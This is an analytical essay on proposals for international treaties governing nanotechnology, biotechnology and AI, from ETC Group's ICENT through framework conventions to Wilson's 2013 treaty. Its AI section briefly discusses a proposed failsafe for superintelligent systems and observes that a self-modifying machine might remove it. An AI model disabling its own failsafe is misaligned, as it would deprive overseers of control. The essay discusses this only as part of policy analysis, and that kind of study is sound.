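ETC Group, a campaigning organisation based in Canada, wanted to keep products from the public until someone had assessed them. In 2002 it called for a moratorium on the release of manufactured nanoparticles, which are ordinary nanomaterials, until laboratories had protocols to protect their workers, governments had rules suited to such small particles, and the particles had been shown to be safe. Three years later, hundreds of nanotechnology products were on the market, according to the group's *NanoGeoPolitics* (2005). In late 2004 the group also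 called for a moratorium on synthetic biology, the design and construction of new organisms.

ETC Group proposed a permanent system because fighting each technology separately meant starting late every time. Its International Convention for the Evaluation of New Technologies (ICENT) would be a binding UN treaty covering any significant new technology. A committee of all member states would watch for emerging technologies and put each through three phases of assessment, the first lasting a year and the others a year or more. The committee would then recommend "dismissal, delay or diffusion", and a conference of member states would decide. Reviews would follow 10, 20 and 30 years after release. A second committee would help spread suitable technologies and preserve traditional ones, and an independent centre would offer governments a second opinion.

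To pass the assessment, a technology would need to be safe, bring social and economic benefits, and increase the diversity of technologies in use. The conference could therefore reject a harmless technology because it would mainly enrich a few companies. ETC Group chose these broad criteria deliberately, since it regarded technology as political. It wanted a technology's promoters to prove that it would not harm the environment, human rights or communities. It argued that industry and the richer countries would also gain, since early assessment would make public opposition more predictable. But a government with a strong nanotechnology industry would have to give its competitors a vote on its products, which is a large concession for that benefit.

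In *Why Technology Assessment?* (2011), written before the UN's 2012 environmental summit in Rio de Janeiro, ETC Group added geoengineering, the deliberate large-scale alteration of the climate or oceans. It proposed that no country should unilaterally deploy a technology whose effects cross borders. It also warned of "jurisdiction shopping", in which a technology banned in one country moves to another that knows less about the risks.

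ICENT was better suited to commercial products than to laboratory catastrophes. Research would normally continue during the assessment, although the committee could order otherwise. The Dutch bird flu experiment, for instance, was not going to lead to a product, and the danger began when the virus was created. ETC Group also expected negotiation and ratification to take eight to ten years, so the system would start work in 2015 at the earliest.

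The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a policy research group in New York, objected that a halt would be dangerous. An ETC Group report had recommended a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. The center replied in *Shutdown of nanotech irresponsible and dangerous, says CRN* (2003) that trying to shut down molecular nanotechnology worldwide would drive research underground and could create an unstable black market. It agreed that the benefits should reach all of society, but thought that more research would achieve this sooner. It also complained that the report treated biotechnology, nanomaterials and molecular nanotechnology as one problem when each needed separate rules.

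The complaint about mixing technologies is fair, and ICENT partly addressed it by assessing them one at a time. The black-market argument is stronger against Howard's Version B than against a pause in selling new particles. Howard had already suggested an answer to it, which was that terrorists could get such weapons only by stealing or diverting what advanced laboratories had developed, so there would be little to steal if the laboratories never did the work.

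Whether a ban on molecular assemblers would work depends on how hard they are to develop. If building one took thousands of scientists and a national budget, a ban among the leading countries could work, because a black market couldn't build one. If a small team could build one, a ban would stop only the teams that obeyed the law. In 2003 nobody could say which was true, because nobody had built one.

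### Banning weapons before they exist

Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at the University of Dortmund, proposed "preventive arms control" as a middle course. This means prohibiting a weapon before armed forces deploy it. He set out the approach in a report, *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control* (2005), and at greater length in *Military Nanotechnology* (2006). During the Cold War, governments had found it very hard to give up new weapons, such as missiles with several warheads, once they had them. Altmann expected most military uses of nanotechnology to be ten or more years away, which left time to act.

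Altmann assessed each possible use by asking whether it would undermine existing treaties or the laws of war, make war or an arms race more likely, or endanger people and society in peacetime. He then weighed the danger against any useful applications. He judged tiny robots dangerous by almost all of these criteria. An army could hide them in an enemy's territory before a war, ready to attack command posts without warning, and a criminal could send one under a door to kill someone asleep. His report recommended limits in seven areas, and most of the bans would apply from the development stage.

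| Area | Proposed limit | Exception or fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered sensors | No self-contained sensors smaller than 3–5 cm | Important civilian uses |
| Conventional weapons | No metal-free small arms or ammunition; no missiles smaller than 20–50 cm | Fireworks and rescue rockets |
| Changes to the human body | Ten-year moratorium on implants and other alterations | Direct medical purposes |
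| Larger robots | No reusable armed vehicles without a crew | If states refuse, a human must decide to fire |
| Small robots | No mobile artificial systems smaller than 20–50 cm | Space exploration, damaged buildings, pipes, surgery |
| Satellites | No space weapons of any kind | Small satellites for other purposes, under regulation |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Keep the existing bans and clarify what they cover | None |

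Altmann chose size limits because an outsider can measure a robot's length but cannot see its software or how independently it can act. The uncrewed weapons already in service were more than a metre long, so a limit of half a metre would not force any army to scrap them. As worded, the rule would also prohibit the free-roaming self-copying machines that Howard feared, without banning the rest of nanotechnology.

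He also proposed a way to cover machines that destroy cells mechanically, which might otherwise fall outside the chemical and biological weapons conventions. The parties could declare that any damage to life processes by an agent smaller than a cell counts as "chemical action", and that the biological convention includes partly or wholly artificial microbes. This would require an agreed interpretation at a review conference but no new treaty.

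A review of the book in Forum on Physics & Society praised Altmann for leaving helpful devices and existing products alone, because interfering with them would make his proposals harder to accept. He mostly did, but the ban on armed uncrewed vehicles would have required the United States to stop arming its Predator drones with Hellfire missiles. Several of the bans also placed substantial limits on civilians. Hobbyists could not fly robots smaller than the size limit outdoors, which would outlaw the palm-sized toy drones now widely sold. Altmann restricted toy and hobby robots because he feared accidents and misuse, but such limits made his middle course more restrictive than it first appears.

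He answered several objections in the report. Some people thought that arms control had lost its purpose when the Cold War ended. He replied that the United States, Russia and China still prepared for possible wars with one another, and that each would feel pressure to match the others' new weapons. Others considered terrorists the greater threat. Much like Howard, he answered that terrorists were unlikely to develop such weapons themselves, so limits on the advanced countries would also restrict what terrorists could obtain. He conceded that the banned systems could help soldiers on UN peace missions, but thought the gain too small to justify an arms race.

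The hardest objection was that the leading country had little reason to agree. Altmann estimated that the United States was spending four to ten times as much on military nanotechnology as the rest of the world combined. He argued that this lead would allow it to pause for years without falling behind, and that any weapon it developed would eventually reach its enemies through exports or imitation. He cited the 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons as evidence that the United States had accepted limits before. But he recognised that the US government of the time preferred to act alone, and suggested that other countries might conclude treaties without it, as they had with the 1997 convention on landmines. Such a treaty might put political pressure on the United States, but would not bind it.

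## Could states agree on institutions first and obligations later?

Howard, Altmann, and Annas and colleagues asked governments to accept bans as soon as they joined a treaty, but governments had little reason to do that for a danger nobody had demonstrated. In 2006 Kenneth Abbott, Gary Marchant and Douglas Sylvester, three law professors at Arizona State University, instead proposed a framework convention for nanotechnology. This is a treaty that sets up institutions and procedures first and leaves most obligations to later agreements called protocols. Governments would start by setting up an organisation to study the technology, and would agree on rules once they knew what needed regulating.

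### How a framework convention works

A framework convention is an ordinary treaty that leaves out most of the difficult obligations. *A Framework Convention for Nanotechnology?* (Abbott, Marchant and Sylvester, 2006) describes what it contains. The negotiators define the field and the goal, and state general principles, such as taking precautions or making allowances for poorer countries. They also create institutions, the most important of which is the conference of the parties, a regular meeting of all the member governments that can adopt further rules. A scientific committee usually advises it. Governments must support research, share information and report on what they are doing at home. These duties can be quite detailed even when the convention hardly restricts anyone's conduct.

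Binding limits come later, usually in a protocol, which is a further treaty attached to the convention. A government that belongs to the convention can normally refuse to join the protocol. But the protocol's negotiators already have a place to meet, a set of procedures and shared data, so they should be able to work faster than they could without the convention.

The main attraction is that governments can begin while they still disagree about the science. A government that doubts the danger can join without committing to much, and research and reporting may then settle the doubt. Abbott and colleagues also expect regular meetings to build trust, so that governments gradually accept commitments they would have refused at the start. The form is still in use, for example in the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI.

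Allyn Taylor and Ruth Roemer, who advised the World Health Organization on its tobacco treaty, identified two drawbacks of this approach: delay, and a loss of political pressure once governments have completed the first stage. The second is easy to underestimate. Abbott and colleagues count the chance for governments to "demonstrate" that they are taking a problem seriously as an advantage of a framework convention, but that chance is also useful to a government that intends to do nothing more.

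### Ozone and climate

The treaties on the ozone layer and on climate change both followed this model, with very different results.

| Step | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Framework convention adopted | Vienna, 1985 | New York, 1992 |
| First protocol with binding cuts adopted | Montreal, 1987 | Kyoto, 1997 |
| Protocol in force | 1989 | 2005 |
| First binding cuts | Industrialised countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the late 1990s | Industrialised countries to cut emissions by about 5 percent from 1990 levels by 2008–2012 |

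Some of the governments that adopted the ozone convention in March 1985 were not convinced that they needed to act. They accepted it because it did not commit them to specific measures, according to a passage by the legal scholar Daniel Bodansky that Abbott and colleagues quote. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987, and governments then tightened it repeatedly. In 1990 they agreed to end most production of the main chemicals, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), in industrialised countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline to 1996. Governments can tighten the limits on a chemical the protocol already covers by a two-thirds vote, which binds even those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

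The convention was not the only reason for this success. Marchant and Sylvester (2006), in *Transnational Models for Regulation of Nanotechnology*, argue that the Montreal Protocol became feasible only when DuPont, the main manufacturer of CFCs, found substitutes and agreed to stop making CFCs. This simplifies the order of events, because DuPont supported international limits in 1986 but did not promise to end production until March 1988, six months after governments adopted the protocol. Their broader point still holds because a few companies made the chemicals and the largest could expect to sell the replacements.

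The climate negotiators had only 18 months, because the UN wanted a treaty ready for its 1992 summit in Rio de Janeiro. They disagreed about whether to include binding cuts and settled for a framework, in which industrialised countries accepted a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. At Rio, 154 governments signed it, but binding cuts took another 13 years to come into force and did not apply to the United States.

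Abbott and colleagues concede that the climate convention "has not been an overwhelming substantive success", and global emissions kept rising under it. They blame the politics and economics of the problem, and think the institutions worked well. Governments had to publish inventories of their emissions, which gave later negotiators good data. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reviewed the research. Even sceptical governments such as those of the United States and Saudi Arabia took part in the panel, which made its conclusions harder for them to dismiss.

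The ozone convention succeeded and the climate convention disappointed, even though their institutions were similar. The difference lay mostly in what governments were asked to give up. Replacing CFCs affected a few industries, while cutting greenhouse gases affects almost every part of an economy. A framework convention can speed up an agreement that the main countries and companies are nearly ready to make, but there is less evidence that it can persuade reluctant ones.

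### The case for a nanotechnology convention

Abbott, Marchant and Sylvester thought that any regulation of nanotechnology should meet four requirements.

It should be flexible, because many of the products and risks were still unforeseeable, and innovative, because regulators lacked the data to set traditional limits, such as a maximum safe exposure for workers. Regulators would have to rely at first on disclosure, guidelines for safe working and programmes in which companies took responsibility for their products throughout their use. These measures required the cooperation of researchers and industry.

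Regulation should also be international, to avoid a repeat of the trade disputes over genetically modified food. Finally, it should be official, because the authors doubted that the informal discussions already under way between governments, companies and campaigners would reassure the public or allow a quick response to an accident. They drew this lesson partly from ICANN, the private organisation that manages internet addresses, whose own board concluded in 2002 that "a purely private organization will not work" and asked for more government involvement.

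They believed that a framework convention could meet all four requirements. Their convention would have a scientific committee to assess particular products and recommend ways of controlling their risks, and might have task forces on workplaces, the environment, food and medicine. Companies would have their own advisory committee, and campaigners could attend meetings as observers. Governments could negotiate minimum safety standards with industry and require companies to report on them. The proposal was aimed at ordinary nanotechnology products rather than self-copying machines, although the parties could have added a protocol on molecular nanotechnology if it ever became practical.

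They argued that nanotechnology might be easier to regulate internationally than older problems because it was new. A climate treaty has to change established industries and divide responsibility for past emissions. Rules for nanotechnology would apply mostly to future activity, so fewer companies would have existing practices to defend. Rich and poor countries also disagreed less sharply about nanotechnology than about climate. Marchant and Sylvester made a similar argument about weapons. The 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons let the countries that already had them keep them, which other members have resented ever since. A treaty on nanotechnology weapons would therefore be fairer, and probably more stable, if governments agreed on it before any country had such weapons.

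But the same article by Marchant and Sylvester contains a strong argument against expecting an early treaty. Environmental treaties take so many resources to negotiate that governments usually attempt them only for substances already known to do serious damage. The Stockholm Convention of 2001 began with 12 highly toxic chemicals, nearly all of which governments had already banned or were willing to ban. Marchant and Sylvester found it "difficult to imagine" governments making a similar effort over hypothetical risks from nanotechnology. When a technology is new, fewer companies will oppose a treaty, but few people have been harmed and are demanding one.

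The Stockholm Convention illustrates another difficulty. Its most controversial provision, which allowed the parties to add more chemicals later, was the main obstacle to approval by the US Senate. A framework convention depends on provisions of that kind. Governments may accept its initial obligations because they are weak, but a cautious government will also consider what it might have to accept later. Drafters can reassure such a government by letting each state decide whether to join a protocol, but then the most reckless states can stay out of the most important rules.

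### Too early, too late, or both?

In August 2008 the Environmental Law Reporter's annual review reprinted a shorter version of the article with three responses. All three commentators saw some merit in the idea but disagreed about whether the time was right for it.

Lynn Bergeson, a Washington lawyer who specialised in chemical regulation, thought it was probably too early for a convention on nanotechnology. In *Regulation, Governance, and Nanotechnology*, she pointed out that there was already a good deal of international cooperation. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which consists mostly of rich countries, was running six projects on the safety of nanomaterials, including one to test a representative set of them. The International Organization for Standardization was working on terminology, measurement and safety. Bergeson saw these efforts as a loose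 framework that already served some of the purposes of a convention. She thought negotiating a formal treaty would take experts away from them and cause a "divisive rancor" that might threaten the technology's commercial survival. She still expected that the time for a convention would come.

Her objection about cost is reasonable, since the same few experts would probably have had to do both jobs. But the existing projects were voluntary, and nobody had the authority to turn their findings into rules. They were a closer substitute for a convention's scientific committee than for its conference of the parties.

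David Rejeski, who directed the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies at the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, doubted in *Comment on A Framework Convention for Nanotechnology?* that governments wanted to regulate. More than 25 countries had national nanotechnology programmes, and the United States was spending over $1 billion a year on its programme. Many governments treated the field as a matter of national prestige, which made any regulation seem to help foreign competitors. Representatives of 25 countries and the European Union had begun discussing responsible development in 2004, but four years of meetings had produced no binding code or agreement. Most governments assumed that their existing domestic laws would be enough. The US Environmental Protection Agency had decided to treat nanoscale materials like the same substances in bulk, although people made them that small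 largely to give them different properties.

Governments had already invested heavily in winning the race, even if the industry was young. This is the best reply to the claim that a young technology has few entrenched interests.

Rejeski suggested four ways forward. The European Union and the United States, by far the largest investors, might make an agreement that others could join. Companies might demand uniform rules if different cities and states began to impose their own, as Berkeley in California was already doing. A series of accidents might force governments to act, as disasters had often done in environmental and public health policy. Or governments might accept that they had missed the opportunity with nanotechnology and try to regulate synthetic biology in time. That field had more obvious military uses, which might get politicians' attention sooner. Most of the research was also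 in Europe and the United States, so fewer governments would have to agree.

Brent Blackwelder, president of the environmental group Friends of the Earth, thought a convention would come too late. Nanoparticles were already in more than 600 consumer products, including food packaging. In *Comment on A Framework Convention for Nanotechnology?*, Blackwelder (2008) called for an immediate moratorium on this use in the United States and worldwide, much as ETC Group had demanded earlier. The moratorium would last until governments had suitable rules. He wrote that the climate agreements "have not worked" and had wasted a decade and a half, and he considered the Montreal Protocol's quick results an exception.

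He also noticed a problem with learning first and regulating later. Because companies did not have to label products containing nanoparticles, nobody could tell who had been exposed to them. If the particles made people ill, researchers would have no unexposed group for comparison and might never identify the cause. A framework convention depends on knowledge growing while governments wait, but widespread unlabelled use could prevent that. The convention could require labels from the outset, but this would impose on companies the sort of obligation that framework conventions usually postpone.

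Blackwelder's alternative, a worldwide moratorium, would need more agreement than a convention. He therefore wanted the United States to act first and encourage other countries to follow. That could have protected American consumers quickly, but it would not have restrained foreign laboratories.

### One treaty for every risky technology

Abbott (2011) later proposed a broader treaty in *An International Framework Agreement on Scientific and Technological Innovation and Regulation*. The treaty would cover nanotechnology, biotechnology, robotics, information technology, applied cognitive science, synthetic biology and technologies not yet invented. One advantage of this breadth is that governments could use the same institutions and add a protocol for each technology, rather than negotiate a new convention each time.

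Abbott wrote that direct international regulation "is not a realistic option", partly because few if any international organisations can make binding rules for companies or researchers. His treaty would therefore leave regulation to national governments. It was meant to coordinate them and "steer" them through persuasion, incentives and pressure from other governments. It would also give money and technical help to countries that lacked the staff to regulate well.

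He thought governments needed steering because competition encourages them to regulate too little. A country with loose rules may attract research and investment while its neighbours bear some of the danger. He compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if everyone cooperated. But persuasion is a weak remedy for a prisoner's dilemma. Information can help a government that misunderstands the risk, while one that understands it and still benefits from lax rules needs a penalty or reward large enough to change its mind.

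The members would promise to support research on new technologies from the earliest possible stage and to share what they learned about the risks, while protecting trade secrets. They would also give each other advance notice of new laws and policies that might cause harm abroad, for example to trade. Abbott's list of commitments contains no duty to give notice of a dangerous experiment. A government might therefore have to warn other countries before restricting imports of a modified virus, but if its own scientists planned to create the virus, it would have only the general duty to share information.

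Abbott also had to find an organisation to run the treaty. UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, had almost every country as a member, but it concentrated on ethics and development, and past political disputes had damaged its standing. He preferred the OECD, which had a large expert staff and already worked on nanotechnology and biotechnology. However, it had only 30 members at the time, not including China, India or Brazil, so Abbott asked for special arrangements to include non-members. The limited membership would be a serious drawback for a treaty about catastrophic risk, since China was already one of the leading research countries and might not accept rules made in an organisation it could not control.

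### The turn to soft law

The authors became less confident in a treaty over the next few years. In *Transnational Regulation of Nanotechnology* (2010), Abbott, Sylvester and colleagues wrote that formal international regulation was unlikely to be feasible "anytime soon". They noted that very little had come of the early calls for common rules and that the time for progress might be running out, and they turned to less formal ways of coordinating governments. Marchant and Sylvester had already recommended informal steps first in 2006, with a framework convention perhaps to follow, and Abbott's broader treaty would have encouraged voluntary codes alongside its protocols. Abbott was consulting sources for that proposal as early as September 2009, so its later publication date does not mean that he had regained his optimism.

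In *Soft Law Oversight Mechanisms for Nanotechnology* (2012), Abbott, Marchant and Corley explained why nanotechnology was difficult to regulate by traditional means. It covered many different products, and experts had not agreed on a definition. It was changing quickly and its risks were uncertain, while its expected benefits discouraged governments from acting firmly. Voluntary codes and standards could draw on industry's expertise and adapt more quickly.

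The article reviewed eleven American, European and international schemes. None included significant monitoring or gave companies a strong incentive to comply. Many of the rules were also too vague to test. Under the European Union's code, for example, research should be "safe, ethical and contribute to sustainable development", which almost any scientist could claim to satisfy.

The better schemes gave more practical guidance. DuPont and the campaign group Environmental Defense published a six-step method for assessing a nanomaterial's risks from production to disposal. People had downloaded it about 10,000 times by March 2011, and the International Organization for Standardization based a standard on it. But there was little public information about whether companies followed it.

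The Foresight Institute's guidelines discouraged building the machines that Joy and Howard had feared, self-copying nanomachines that could operate on their own. Abbott and colleagues credit the guidelines with helping to build a strong ethical consensus against such machines, and note that a design study for the US space agency NASA took care to comply. This is some evidence that a voluntary code can influence researchers early. But complying was easy, because nobody could build the machines and so nobody had to give up a profit or a weapon.

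The article concluded that soft law would remain a necessary complement to regulation and urged governments to strengthen it. This is in tension with the fourth requirement of 2006, that oversight should be official, and the 2012 article acknowledged that private schemes may fail to win public trust. The authors turned to soft law mainly because they had concluded that traditional regulation could not keep up and that a treaty was not coming, not because they had found that voluntary codes worked better than they once thought.

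### Would the rules arrive in time?

Adding rules step by step suits a harm that builds up gradually. If a nanoparticle slowly damaged workers' lungs, doctors might detect the first cases, the scientific committee could study them, and governments could restrict the particle before it harmed many more people. The ozone treaties worked this way. Scientists could measure the damage while there was still time to limit it, and the ozone layer could recover once countries stopped using the chemicals.

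An engineered pandemic or a runaway self-copying machine might not give states the chance to add obligations later. The first clear proof of the danger might be the catastrophe itself, and if it caused extinction, nobody would be left to adopt a protocol. Abbott recognized part of this problem when he wrote that new technologies require preliminary action before any concrete problem has appeared, "then very fast action once problems do appear". Framework conventions have been slow. Even the ozone treaties, the celebrated success, took almost four years to get from the convention to a protocol in force, while a contagious virus can spread around the world in weeks.

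Votes that bind every member would shorten the delay, but in the ozone treaties such votes can only tighten limits that states have already accepted. States could also write the limits in advance and have them apply automatically after a warning sign, such as the first machine to copy itself outside a laboratory. Abbott's outline does not include such a trigger. A trigger would require governments to agree early on which events count, and it would fail if the warning sign were itself the catastrophe.

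Framework conventions are more promising for hazards that give warning through near misses. The bird flu experiments of 2011, for example, revealed a danger without killing anyone. If a convention on biotechnology had already existed, its scientific committee could have reviewed the experiments, and its members could have begun work on a protocol setting laboratory standards without waiting for an outbreak. For such hazards, even a slow framework convention would probably be better than no treaty.

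If a hazard might give no warning, it would be safer to restrict the work first and relax the limits as evidence of safety accumulated. An unnecessary restriction would delay some benefits, but governments could lift it later, whereas they could not reverse an extinction. Blackwelder wanted restrictions to come first for nanoparticles in food. Applying this approach internationally would require governments to agree at the start on the limits that a framework convention lets them postpone.

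## What did the 2013 proposal for a treaty covering AI contain?

Wilson's proposed treaty would cover bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI together. From the start, it would set up an international body of experts with the power to restrict or ban dangerous work in every member country. The framework conventions that Abbott and his colleagues favoured would instead have let governments meet first and regulate later. A large enough majority of governments could change Wilson's treaty for all of them. He outlined its contents in about eleven pages but did not draft any articles, which left some important points open.

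### One treaty for three technologies

Wilson rejected the alternative of extending existing treaties piece by piece, because their drafters had not been thinking of worldwide catastrophes and governments would have had to change the texts radically.

He wanted the same rules in every country. If only some countries regulated, dangerous work could move to the others, as Seed had threatened to do with his cloning work. Countries racing to develop a technology might also neglect safety. For AI, he took this point from the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a Californian organisation concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, which had warned of an arms race "won by the competitor most willing to trade off safety measures for speed". A government might also hesitate to restrict its own industry while foreign rivals remained unregulated.

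Another reason he put all three technologies into one treaty was that he expected them to merge. His examples include a weapon that uses a nanoparticle to carry a lethal engineered organism and release it when it detects certain genes in the victim, and an AI that invents new products of nanotechnology or bioengineering. A single treaty would also give the public one place to argue about which risks to accept. Finally, scientists would probably discover more dangers, and governments could add these to an existing treaty faster than they could negotiate a new one.

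The arguments about havens and races are good, but they support a treaty with many members, which could still cover a single subject. A worldwide treaty on engineered viruses alone would close the havens for them. The merging of technologies is also a weaker reason for a broad treaty than it seems, because the gene-seeking weapon would violate the Biological Weapons Convention whatever carried the organism. The possibility of unknown dangers does favour a broad treaty, but a government that objected only to its controls on AI would have to reject its controls on viruses as well.

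### A regulator made up of experts

Wilson modelled the expert body on the US Environmental Protection Agency, which writes and enforces detailed rules under laws passed by Congress. His treaty would play the role of those laws. The experts could require permits, restrict product design, set laboratory safety rules and demand reports from whole industries. For some activities, they could require studies of the likely effects on health, society and the environment. They could also ban a technology completely. They would apply a precautionary standard, acting without waiting for proof of harm, and could penalise violators who had not yet hurt anyone.

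The members would include scientists, lawyers, government officials and representatives of civil society, with a fair balance between world regions. The officials would need to understand various national legal systems and at least one of the technologies. Civil society members would tell the others how much risk the public was willing to accept, and whether it wanted a particular technology at all. Here Wilson relied on the argument of Annas and colleagues that only a body representing the whole world should decide whether to alter the human species.

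He did not explain who would appoint the members, how long they would serve or how they would reach decisions. These omissions are serious because if governments could appoint and replace the experts, they could control the body without voting against it.

The article also leaves unclear whom the experts would regulate. It gives them "general regulatory authority" in every member state, which suggests rules that bind companies and laboratories directly. In his popular summary of December 2012, Wilson instead had each country pass its own laws on matters such as laboratory safety, dangerous publications and the sale of machines that make DNA, with the experts or a separate court monitoring progress. Treaties normally work this way. Abbott had called the alternative, direct international regulation, unrealistic.

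### How the votes would work

Governments would keep two controls over the experts. To change the treaty, for example by adding a new technology, the experts would draft a resolution, which would bind every party once a majority or two-thirds of the parties had voted for it. Governments could also vote, by a majority or two-thirds, to override a decision the experts had made under the existing treaty. Wilson did not choose between the two thresholds in either case.

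A high voting threshold would have opposite effects in the two cases. If 190 states joined, a two-thirds rule would require 127 of them to approve any change to the treaty, which would protect reluctant governments. But if overriding the experts also took two-thirds, a ban would stand even if 126 governments voted to lift it. With simple majorities, 96 votes would be enough to do either. No single country, however powerful, could block a decision under any of these rules.

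Wilson used the two-thirds vote in the Montreal Protocol as his precedent. But that vote can only tighten existing limits, while his proposal would have let experts and a majority of governments add a new technology to the treaty. The ozone negotiators also protected the countries with the most at stake. In the original 1987 text, the two-thirds majority had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. A later version requires separate majorities among developing countries and among all others. Wilson proposed no such weighting, so countries without an AI or biotechnology industry could have written the rules for those that had one.

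The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES), which he mentions for other purposes, offered a milder model. Two-thirds of the members voting can add a species to its main protected lists, but a state that objects has 90 days to exempt itself by entering a reservation. A similar exemption would have made his treaty easier to join, but it would also have let states opt out of rules on contagious viruses and become the havens the treaty was supposed to eliminate.

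In the popular summary, Wilson conceded that countries "would want to have veto power" over the experts. This agrees with the article if he meant that governments could overrule the experts by a joint vote. But if each country had its own veto, the experts could have regulated only the governments that consented.

### The public, the profession and the journals

The treaty would oblige the experts to consider public opinion. A separate office would organise large public events, collect people's views on the technologies and pass them on to the experts and the member states. The events could be anything from a conference to a series of town-hall meetings, and Wilson left the choice to civil society groups, which would help to draft the treaty. The experts would have to invite comments before any major decision that was not urgent. Governments and companies would have to report on their work.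 Each state would also have to distribute information without waiting for people to ask for it, in whatever way suited its culture.

Wilson expected the civil society members of the expert body to argue strongly for the views collected at these events. But people who attend a public meeting on nanotechnology are unlikely to be typical of the public, so well-organised campaigners could have promoted their views both at the meetings and on the expert body. He also did not explain what the experts should do when the publics of different countries disagreed, as they had for years about genetically modified crops.

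Scientists would have to take training in the catastrophic risks of their field and follow a code of conduct that covered their colleagues and supervisors as well as themselves, because Wilson did not trust people to judge the risks of work on which their careers depended. He modelled this on American bar associations, which lawyers must join to practise. These associations punish misconduct and require members to report one another's serious violations. The international experts would decide what counted as misconduct, and national associations would adapt the rules to local needs. The code would also apply to privately funded research, which was a growing share of the work.

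A bar association has power over lawyers because practising law without a licence is illegal. Scientists generally don't need a licence to do research, and programmers don't need one to write a program. For the associations to have similar power, governments would first have had to outlaw unlicensed research, a much bigger step than adopting a code.

The proposal on dangerous publications grew out of a protest by Joy and Kurzweil in 2005. After the US health department released the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus, they compared this to publishing the design of a nuclear weapon and called for an international agreement among scientific organisations. Wilson wanted governments to create the oversight system and to extend it to all three technologies. A panel under the expert body would weigh the danger of releasing information against the benefits. It could make scientists remove sensitive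 details, but could not block publication of their research entirely.

Such a panel would have given legal force to the kind of advice that *Science* and *Nature* followed voluntarily in the bird flu case. However, Wilson did not say that researchers must submit their work to the panel before sharing it, so a scientist could present the sensitive details at a conference or post them online before the panel had seen them.

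### The provisions on AI

AI was a small part of the proposed treaty. Wilson treated it as a future danger and admitted that superhuman AI "seems a long way off". He cited an estimate that one human brain had as much processing power as all the general-purpose computers in the world in 2007. He still counted AI as an existential risk, "even if the chance of this risk materializing is enormously low".

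Much of his material on AI came from the Singularity Institute and Kurzweil. He used the institute's publications to explain how a machine might improve itself and several ways it might go wrong. His dates were Kurzweil's, taken from an article in *Time* magazine. Kurzweil expected engineers to reverse-engineer the human brain by the mid-2020s, and machine intelligence to reach about a billion times the sum of all human intelligence by 2045. He based these forecasts on the computing power a person could buy for $1,000, which by his account had doubled roughly every two years since 1900.

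That curve measures the price of hardware. It does not show how much hardware is needed for intelligence, or whether anyone would know how to program it. Engineers have not reverse-engineered the brain, although AI has advanced very quickly by other routes.

Wilson was not a specialist in AI. An early version of the paper said the Singularity Institute taught graduate students and executives and developed AI. When GCRI, the institute Wilson worked with, announced the paper on its website, a reader pointed out that the Singularity Institute did neither, and Wilson corrected the text. The mistake did not affect the argument, but the proposal contained little technical detail about AI because Wilson relied on a few advocates and popular articles.

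The article contains only one concrete rule for AI, given as an example in its discussion of precaution. When nobody could work out the probability of a catastrophe, the experts would decide how to prevent the worst case, and states would have to take those steps if the cost was modest. Wilson suggested that one such step might be to require an "approved failsafe mechanism" in every superintelligent AI with direct or indirect control over weapons.

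Governments would have given up little under this rule, since few of them want a weapon they cannot stop. But Wilson did not describe the failsafe mechanism or how anyone would test it, and his own account of the danger gives reasons to doubt that the rule would work. A machine that could rewrite its own program might remove the failsafe. The rule also would not cover a machine whose goals conflicted with human interests but which controlled no weapons at first. The word "indirect" might cover a system that could break into a military network, but Wilson did not indicate that he meant it so broadly.

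The rule would also have applied late, because it covered only AI that was already superintelligent, and Good's argument implied that a machine might pass quickly from human ability to far beyond it. The experts could have used their general powers to regulate earlier stages of development, but Wilson did not suggest what they should require. For AI, his treaty was closer to a framework convention than it first appears, because it would have created the institution and left nearly all the rules for later.

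### Which clauses would have worked for software?

The proposal's voting rules and duties to the public do not depend on the type of technology, but other parts assume that there is a dangerous organism, or at least a facility for containing one.

| Provision | Could it have applied to AI software? |
|---|---|
| Permits, bans and impact studies | Yes, if the experts could define which systems were dangerous |
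| Reports from companies | Yes |
| Training and a professional code | Yes, but people working alone would be hard to find |
| Removal of details from publications | Partly; authors could withhold code, but the general method might be enough for others to repeat the work |
| Protection against theft | Yes; Wilson asked for firewalls as well as secure buildings |
| Registration and inspection of facilities | Partly; a program can run in more than one place |
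| Limit on the number of laboratories | Only if the work needed large, identifiable facilities |
| Highest level of biological containment | No |
| Tracking of DNA synthesisers and blocks on dangerous sequences | No, though governments could try similar controls on computer hardware |
| No synthesis of certain deadly viruses until experts prove that a vaccine would work | Not as written |

The idea behind the vaccine condition would have suited AI better than the failsafe did. It forbids scientists to create something dangerous until they have shown that they can prevent a global catastrophe if it escapes. Applied to AI, it would have barred anyone from building a superintelligent machine until the experts were satisfied that people could control it. Wilson did not propose this far more demanding rule.

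### Would governments have handed over these powers?

Some of the institutional ideas came from *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) by Richard Posner, a US appeals court judge known for applying economics to law. Wilson cites the book for specialised science courts and for lawyers who understand science. Posner had also proposed an international environmental agency and an international bioweapons agency (Wiener 2005, *Book Reviews*), as well as a centre for assessing and responding to catastrophes (Quirk 2006). Neither international agency was for AI. Mises Daily connects the environmental agency with global warming, and Posner set superintelligent machines aside because they would need decades of scientific progress (Parson 2007, *The Big One*). Wilson's expert body resembles Posner's environmental agency but has a much wider field. Posner was also more tentative, as he meant his proposals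 for discussion, not immediate action (Stone 2005, *Anti-Prognostication*).

Even so, Quirk thought that Posner's ideas had almost no chance of being adopted, and that giving authority to an international agency was especially problematic. Wilson was asking governments for considerably more than Posner was.

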